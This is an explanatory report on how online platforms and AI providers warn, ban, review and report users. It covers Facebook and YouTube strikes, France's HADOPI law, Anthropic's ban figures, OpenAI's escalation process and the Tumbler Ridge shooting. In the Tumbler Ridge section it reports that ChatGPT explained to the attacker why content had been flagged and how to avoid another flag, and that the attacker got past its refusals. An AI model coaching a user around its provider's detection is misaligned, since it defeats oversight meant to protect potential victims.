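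The researchers applied the regression discontinuity method described earlier at each threshold. A comment's score did not fully determine whether Facebook deleted it, because user reports could lead to the deletion of a low-scoring comment and other systems could prevent the deletion of a high-scoring one. The researchers therefore divided the change in later violations at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and reduced later violations by 0.06 per person, the estimated effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations per person.

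This table shows the estimated effect of deletion and the accompanying penalty. "Violations" are later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, and "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Follow-up period | Violations, first-time offenders | Posts and comments, first-time offenders | Violations, repeat offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −0.12 | −4.6 | −0.11 |
| 14 days | −0.14 | −5.7 | −0.16 |
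| 21 days | −0.20 | −4.0 (n.s.) | −0.17 (n.s.) |
| 28 days | −0.19 | −2.0 (n.s.) | −0.28 |

First-time offenders just below the threshold averaged 0.23 violations in the following week, so deletion with a warning roughly halved the number. Those who were warned also posted less at first, which explains some of the early fall in violations. But after four weeks they were posting almost as much as before and still breaking the rules less often. This suggests that they changed what they wrote without leaving, which is what a provider would want from a penalty.

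Hiding a comment had no significant effect on the commenter's later behaviour. This may be because people didn't notice the penalty, as the study mentions a warning only for deletions. However, Facebook hid comments at a lower score than it deleted them, so people whose comments were hidden may also have differed from those whose comments were deleted.

The study can't separate the effects of deletion, warning and suspension, because Facebook always combined deletion with a warning and added the one-day suspension for repeat offenders. Violations fell about as much among repeat offenders as among first-time ones, but the suspension may still have helped, since repeat offenders might have responded less to a warning alone. The estimates apply only to borderline comments and, like the Twitter results, would miss violations that people had learned to disguise.

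Even so, this is some of the best evidence that an automated account penalty can reduce later violations for weeks.

### Strikes on Facebook and YouTube

In February 2023, Meta made Facebook's penalty system more lenient. The old system had moved quickly to long penalties, such as a 30-day ban on posting. In *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, Bickert (2023), then Meta's vice president of content policy, wrote that the company would now typically start restricting accounts at the seventh violation, after several warnings and explanations. Terrorism, child exploitation and other serious violations would still have immediate consequences.

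Meta had found that nearly 80% of users with few strikes did not break the rules again within 60 days. Bickert took this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation. That may be true, but the figure doesn't establish it, because many of these users would have stopped anyway. The threshold study gives a rough idea of how many. First-time offenders just below Facebook's deletion threshold averaged 0.23 violations in the next week, so at least 77% of them had none, although most had received no warning. A week is much shorter than 60 days, and the two groups aren't the same, but the comparison shows that warnings aren't needed to explain why a high percentage of users offend only once.

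Bickert's argument against long suspensions is more useful to AI providers. A person who can't post for 30 days can't collect further strikes, so the old penalties made it harder to identify persistent violators and sometimes kept them on the site longer. Similarly, an AI provider that suspends a suspicious account for a month learns nothing about its owner in that time. For minor abuse, the provider may do better to warn the user and keep watching, but if the user is seeking help with a weapon, the information gained would not be worth the risk.

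Meta also lets people remove a first strike by completing a short lesson, unless the violation was severe. Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025) reports that 7.1 million Facebook users opened an eligible notice over three months and 2.1 million of them finished the lesson. Nearly half of those who answered a survey said they hadn't known the rule, and more than 35% said Facebook had misunderstood their post. Some were probably making excuses, but if even half were telling the truth, a large share of first strikes went to people who needed information or a correction more than a punishment. Meta did not report whether those who finished the lesson offended less often afterwards.

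YouTube has published similar figures for its own graduated penalties. Until 2019, a first violation led to a strike, and YouTube (2019) reported that 94% of people who received a first strike never got a second. The company then replaced the first strike with a warning. More than 80% of creators who received a warning never broke the rules again, according to YouTube's *An update to Community Guidelines warnings*, which announced optional training courses for warned creators.

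At face value, repeat violations became more common after YouTube softened the first penalty, rising from 6% to somewhere below 20%. The milder penalty might have deterred fewer people, but YouTube might also have become better at detecting violations. In both figures, someone who abandoned a channel and opened another counts as never having violated again, unless YouTube linked the two. "Never" also covers only the time since the penalty, which for some creators may have been a few weeks.

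After the warning, YouTube's penalties escalate quickly. Google says a first strike stops a creator from posting for a week, and a second within 90 days stops them for two more weeks. A third in the same period ends the channel. For someone who earns a living from videos, even the first strike is expensive. An AI provider can put the same pressure on a business that depends on its API, but hardly any on a person with a free account who can switch to a competitor's assistant the same day.

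### France's three-strikes law

France introduced escalating warnings and penalties nationally with its HADOPI law, named after the agency created to enforce it. The agency monitored peer-to-peer networks, where users share files directly with one another. It sent an email after the first detected copyright infringement and a registered letter after the second. A third infringement within a year could lead to court and the loss of internet access for up to a month. Parliament first passed the law in May 2009, but the agency didn't send its first notices until September 2010.

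*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. The French trend matched the average of the other countries until March 2009, then rose above it and stayed there until the data ended in May 2011. The researchers estimate that France's graduated response law raised sales there by 22–25%. Sales rose by about 30% for rap and hip-hop, which were heavily pirated, and by 7% for genres such as classical and jazz. This suggests that pirates had started buying music, although the differences between genres were not statistically significant.

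The four largest record companies supplied the data, and the music industry's trade body paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version. That is a reason for some caution, but a stronger one is that sales began to rise 18 months before anyone received a notice, when the French parliament was debating the law and the press was covering it. An earlier draft also compared the six months before the first notices with the six months after and found an effect "close to zero and statistically insignificant" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2012). Publicity about the law may have changed what people bought, but the sales data show no sign that the warnings did.

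*Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) reports less favourable results for the law, from a survey of 2,000 French internet users in May 2012. On average, respondents put the chance of being caught at 36%. About 22% downloaded illegally through the monitored networks, and 30% used other illegal sources that the agency didn't monitor.

People who thought they were likely to be detected pirated slightly less, but the piracy could explain the belief, since someone who has pirated for years without a warning will think detection unlikely. After correcting for this statistically, the researchers found that perceived risk had no significant effect on whether or how often people used the monitored networks. They also found signs that monitoring only some sources led people with many pirates among their friends to switch to unmonitored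 ones.

The two evaluations conflict less than they seem to, because Danaher and colleagues measured sales while Arnold and colleagues measured self-reported piracy and fear of detection. Arnold and colleagues suggest that public education and better information about legal services caused the rise in sales. However, the agency's own campaign didn't begin until mid-2010, so news coverage is a more likely cause of the early rise. Neither study could measure what happened to individuals after a warning, and only 3.6% of those surveyed had received one.

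The agency had sent 2.4 million first warnings, 250,000 second warnings and fewer than 1,000 third warnings, according to Arnold and colleagues. About nine in ten people who got a first warning didn't get a second, but that figure, like YouTube's 94%, doesn't show that they stopped. The totals would be much the same if many had switched to sources that the agency didn't watch, or if it hadn't caught them again.

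Arnold and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a ladder that begins with a warning may not stop people from starting to pirate. A person can begin pirating and decide whether to quit when the warning arrives, so fear of detection should affect how much they pirate but not whether they start. *Digital Piracy Under a Graduated Response Policy*, a later paper by the same group, shows that better detection can even increase piracy, and that only a harsher punishment always deters it. A possible reason, based on their earlier model, is that someone who expects to lose access soon has a reason to take more now.

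The theory fits AI misuse uncomfortably well, because someone who wants only one dangerous answer may have it before the first warning arrives.

### What Anthropic's ban counts show

Anthropic reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic's February 2025 update), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic's July 2026 update).

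| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals as a share of bans | Reversals as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

Anthropic has not explained the eightfold rise or broken the bans down by reason. In early 2025, the company cited only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for a ban. By the time it published the figure for late 2025, it had added breaches of its terms of service and its rules on supported countries, so the change in wording can't explain the jump that followed.

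Stricter enforcement probably explains some of the increase in bans. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which covers the company's filing to sell shares to the public, reports that customers who broke its rules accounted for an estimated 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic told investors that tighter restrictions could slow its growth. More users and automated sign-ups could also have raised the number of bans. Child abuse material accounts for very little of the increase, since Anthropic's 15,079 child-safety reports would equal 0.13% of the bans even if every report had led to one.

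The company's threat reports don't provide the missing evidence either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in areas such as fraud, surveillance and cyber attacks, but the company chose the cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical of misuse.

The number of bans also doesn't show how many people stopped misusing Claude. If a spammer opens a new account every week and Anthropic bans each one, that adds 26 bans in six months, yet the spammer may send as much spam as before. A rising count could therefore mean better detection, more misuse or more banned users coming back. To tell these apart, Anthropic would have to estimate how many banned users return and what they do next. It would also need to count warnings and suspensions. Anthropic says on its public page that it may warn or suspend users, but it gives numbers only for bans.

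The appeal figures don't show how many bans were mistakes. Reversals equalled 10.6% of appeals, but appeals equalled only 3.5% of bans. If the appealed bans were typical, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million bans would have been mistakes. If every wrongly banned user had appealed and won, there would have been only 42,000 mistakes, or 0.37% of bans. The true number is probably between these, because an honest customer is more likely to appeal than someone running many fake accounts. Even the lower figure is uncertain, since reviewers can wrongly uphold or reverse a ban and may decide an appeal months after the ban.

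Reversals grew about 25-fold between the last two periods, much faster than bans. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have reviewed appeals more generously. An independent check of a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, would distinguish between these explanations and give a real error rate.

### Prior warning under EU law

EU law sometimes requires a warning before a suspension. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, which are hosting services that make users' content public. A platform must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but only after warning them and only for a reasonable period. It must consider how many illegal items a user posted, what share of their posts these were, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. It must also explain this policy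 in its terms and conditions, with examples.

The duty covers only plainly illegal content, while most provider rules go further than the law. Platforms can also set stricter measures for serious crimes such as child sexual abuse, so the article doesn't guarantee every offender a second chance.

For AI assistants, Article 23 matters mainly when users publish something. Anthropic treats certain features of Claude.ai as falling within the act and, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), takes action against accounts that break the rules there. A person who repeatedly published plainly illegal material through a public feature might be entitled to a warning before a suspension under this article. Someone who asked for the same material in a private chat probably would not, because nothing reached the public. Whether that person gets a warning first depends on the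 provider's own policy on penalties.

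## What does human review add, and when are outsiders told?

Banning an account doesn't stop its owner from hurting someone. When a conversation suggests that a person may be about to harm someone else, the provider can escalate the case to a human reviewer, and sometimes on to family or police. In April 2026, OpenAI described how it does this, eleven weeks after a user it had banned killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

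### From a flag to the police

Suppose a man spends several evenings telling ChatGPT how he would like to hurt his former manager. OpenAI looks for such conversations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools. If one of these flags the account, a trained reviewer reads the exchange and the surrounding conversation, and considers any pattern in his earlier behaviour.

The reviewer may find that the man is writing a thriller and dismiss the flag. If he has broken the rules on violence, OpenAI aims to ban him immediately, though he can appeal. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and rate the overall risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It can reach that conclusion even if he never mentions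 a target, a method or a date.

Banning someone and reporting them are separate decisions, and most bans for violence stay between OpenAI and the user.

A reviewer who reads several evenings of conversation has a better chance than a classifier of telling whether a man is writing a thriller or planning real violence. But the reviewer has only the text. The police or the man's family might know whether he owns a gun or has already followed the manager home, but they haven't seen the conversation, so nobody can combine what each side knows unless someone passes information on.

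### The reviewers' workload

If a provider's systems flag 100,000 conversations a week and a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the reviews take about 8,333 hours, enough work for 208 full-time reviewers. If the user intends harm in 1% of those conversations, then in the other 99,000 a stranger reads the private conversation of someone who meant no harm, probably without that person ever knowing.

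Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they review 1,000 real cases and 99,000 harmless ones. If they recognise 90% of the real cases and wrongly escalate 2% of the harmless ones, they pass on 900 real cases and 1,980 harmless ones. More than two-thirds of the escalated cases are then false alarms, which is a good reason to investigate further before calling the police.

Sorting flags by severity before anyone reads them can reduce the work considerably. Suppose an automated score puts 5% of the flags in a top band, and that band contains 80% of the real cases:

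| | Flags a week | Real cases | Minutes per flag | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 100,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 208 |
| Top band | 5,000 | 800 | 30 | 63 |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 200 | 1 | 40 |

The provider now needs about half as many reviewers and can spend six times as long on the most worrying conversations. About one in six flags in the top band is real, so reviewers have more reason to stay alert. But the 200 real cases a week in the lower band now get only a one-minute review, and the provider would miss all of them if it stopped reading that band to save another 40 salaries.

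The result depends on how well the score separates dangerous conversations from harmless ones. A graphic murder scene in a novel may score very high, while a few plain questions from someone planning real violence may score low. Users who disguise what they want may land in the lower band or not be flagged at all, and adding reviewers would not help with conversations that no system has flagged.

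### Accuracy, delay and outcomes

OpenAI's account of its process includes no error rate for its reviewers. The closest available evidence is that clinicians who graded ChatGPT's replies to distressed users often disagreed. They were judging a text in front of them, which is surely easier than deciding whether a stranger will commit violence.

Research on platform moderation is of limited help here. Human raters nearly always agreed with Twitter's classifier about the replies it flagged, but they could judge whether a reply was offensive by reading it. A reviewer of violent chats has to predict what someone will do, and seldom learns whether the prediction was right. If a reviewer clears someone who then does nothing, the decision looks correct whether the person was harmless or changed his mind. Without feedback, reviewers can't easily improve, and the company can't easily tell which ones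 are good.

Repetition may also make reviewers less reliable. The paid testers who approved commands from Anthropic's coding agent caught fewer dangerous ones as a session went on. Violence reviewers may decline in the same way, since most of what they read is probably harmless too, as most of those commands were.

OpenAI's description of the police process doesn't give a typical delay, but the company aims to finish reviewing alerts about self-harm in under an hour. A provider needs staff around the clock to meet a target like that, and 208 full-time reviewers are enough to keep only about 50 on duty at any moment.

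OpenAI referred 15 to 30 cases a year to the authorities, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal. This is the best public figure, though it is second-hand. Some staff reportedly wanted to alert the authorities more often, while the company's lawyers argued for users' privacy. The number may have risen since OpenAI changed its criteria.

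By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Software can match an uploaded image against known abuse material, but staff have to infer whether someone intends to kill. Neither figure shows what the police did with the information or how often they found a real danger.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

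OpenAI's alerts to family and friends concern users who may hurt themselves. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations. OpenAI may alert them to possible acute distress by email, text message or push notification, but it shares only what they need to keep the teenager safe.

Adults can now choose who should receive a similar alert. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user nominates one other adult, who has a week to accept. If the automated system detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they share the concern, the contact receives a brief message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with advice on how to check in but no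 transcript.

Alerting the contact raises fewer privacy problems than calling the police, because the user chose the person and agreed in advance. The warning lets the user speak to the contact first, but it also lets someone who regrets the arrangement stop talking or remove the contact. The feature can't help people who never set it up, including those who feel they have nobody to nominate. Teenagers don't choose who receives the alert, so it could go to a parent who is causing the distress.

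Little is known about how well these alerts work. OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact in May 2026 included no results for the parental alerts, which had already been running for months. Useful figures would include how many alerts OpenAI sends, how often the recipient reaches the person, and how often the person was in danger. OpenAI could ask recipients a week after each alert. Their answers would be imperfect, since a frightened teenager may tell a parent that everything is fine, but OpenAI would at least learn which alerts nobody opened.

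### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge killed their mother and 11-year-old brother at home, shot dead five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) puts the number of injured at 27.

Eight months earlier, the attacker had spent several days describing gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and human reviewers examined it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the conversations, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The company decided not to, judging that the account did not meet its rule's requirement of a "credible and imminent risk of serious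 physical harm to others". It banned the account for breaking its usage policy.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, defended the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the attack. She wrote that staff had not identified credible and imminent planning, based on what they could see in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026).

The ban did not keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public. It then shared that account with the police.

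The second account may have contained the more urgent warnings. In September, Mark Follman of Mother Jones magazine, who had reviewed large parts of the chat history, published the first public description of both accounts. Vennavally-Rao (2026) summarises his findings in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. ChatGPT reportedly told the attacker why the earlier content had led to a flag and how to avoid another. It refused some violent requests, but the attacker got past the refusals. The last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about when school shootings happen.

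Follman says OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. If they didn't, the failure was in detection, because no reviewer had a reason to read the account's conversations, and a lower threshold for calling the police would not have led OpenAI to report them.

The June 2025 decision is different because humans read the conversations and disagreed about them. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit against OpenAI that "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's national police] could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested that claim (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). A call then, eight months before the attack, might have led officers to remove weapons or find the attacker treatment. They might also have visited, found no grounds to act and left.

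OpenAI has argued that Canadian courts should hear the claims brought by victims and families, partly because the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. The company has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the effect of a referral would also have depended on those institutions.

### What OpenAI and Canada changed

OpenAI had already made its referral criteria more flexible "several months" before O'Leary's letter, so apparently before the attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new criteria if it discovered the account today. O'Leary didn't mention any attempt to review accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. Such a review might have flagged this account again in time to report it.

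It is also easy for OpenAI to say after the attack that it would now report this account. The number of other banned accounts that meet the new criteria would be more informative. If only five do, OpenAI has made a small change that happens to cover this case, but if 5,000 do, it has taken on a very different relationship with the police.

O'Leary also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, periodic checks of the thresholds that trigger a flag, and referrals to local support services. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the failure to alert police.

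British Columbia's privacy commissioner has tried to establish what happened. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that the commissioner's office asked OpenAI for information in February, opened an investigation in June when the company did not comply, and ordered it to produce documents in September. OpenAI is challenging the order in court. The province also wants the Criminal Code changed so that someone is accountable for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

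At the federal level, Karadeglija (2026), in *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, found it unclear whether Prime Minister Mark Carney was promising a new law or referring to one already before Parliament. The existing proposal is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which also covers major chatbots. The text published by the Parliament of Canada would affect escalation in two ways:

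- If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a human.
- Operators must tell a new regulator what criteria they use, "if any", to decide when to notify police, and how many notifications they made.

The words "if any" matter because the bill's chatbot duties neither set a reporting threshold nor require operators to have one. The government could add measures by regulation. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises the bill for leaving dozens of important issues to regulation.

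Published counts would replace the second-hand figure of 15 to 30 with an official one. But they wouldn't show whether the referrals were justified, because operators have to describe the circumstances only to the regulator and don't have to report what the police found. The duty to interrupt could also backfire if companies apply it crudely, because some people in crisis already feel that being given only a helpline number is like being hung up on.

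None of this is law yet. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* reported on 5 December 2026 that a parliamentary committee would consider amendments in the new year.

### How low should the threshold be?

The Tumbler Ridge case shows the problem with waiting for an imminent threat before telling the police. Someone may think about an attack for months without mentioning a date to a chatbot. A ban may then remove the company's only way of seeing what the person is doing, as it did here until the second account was discovered. The police can check a worrying conversation against earlier incidents or access to weapons, which no company can do.

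Who should decide is also disputed. OpenAI's managers privately overruled some of their staff on a question of public safety, under a rule the company had written. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a policy brief from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, cites the case in urging Canada to bring consumer chatbots under its online harms law immediately.

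Opponents of more reporting point to the people who would be reported but would never have hurt anyone. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who meet a lower reporting threshold would go on to attack, and that a police visit prevents one attack in five. The police would then visit 5,000 people for each attack they prevented, and 4,995 of them would have been no danger. If every visit were a polite conversation, many people would accept that many visits to save eight lives. But if one visit in 1,000 led to a death, five people would die for each attack prevented, or 50 if visits prevented only one attack in 50.

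All these numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Companies know, or could find out, how many accounts would meet a lower threshold. Only the police can say what their visits lead to, and even they can't observe whether a visit prevented an attack. The balance also varies between countries, since some users live under governments that treat political anger as a threat.

Reporting also affects people the police never visit. Fear of the police already keeps some people from calling crisis lines, and some turn to AI instead because they fear other people's judgement. They may not know that OpenAI's rule on reporting to the police concerns harm to others. If publicity about reporting led even 1% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal thoughts on ChatGPT each week to stop discussing them there, that would be 12,000 people. Some would turn to a friend or a doctor,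 but others might tell nobody. People who want help resisting violent thoughts could also stop talking about them, which would make everyone else less safe.

Legal pressure could push companies to report too much. *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026) appeared in March, before the government introduced Bill C-34. It opposed using an earlier online harms bill to regulate chatbots, after reports that the AI minister might press companies to report more private chats. *Bill C-34’s AI provisions*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, objects to the current bill because it combines unclear duties with penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. Under those conditions, a company risks a large fine if it reports too little, but if it reports too much, most of the harm falls on the users it wrongly reports. A clear legal threshold for reporting would reduce this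 problem if it also protected companies that reasonably decided not to report.

After banning a user, a provider could order a second review or offer the user a conversation with a trained person instead of going straight to the police. These steps do less damage when they are mistaken, so they make sense at a much lower probability of violence than a police referral does. They would have suited the June 2025 account, which worried some of the staff who read it but didn't meet the company's test for calling the police. Family alerts are a less obvious choice when the danger is to others, because relatives may be the people at risk.
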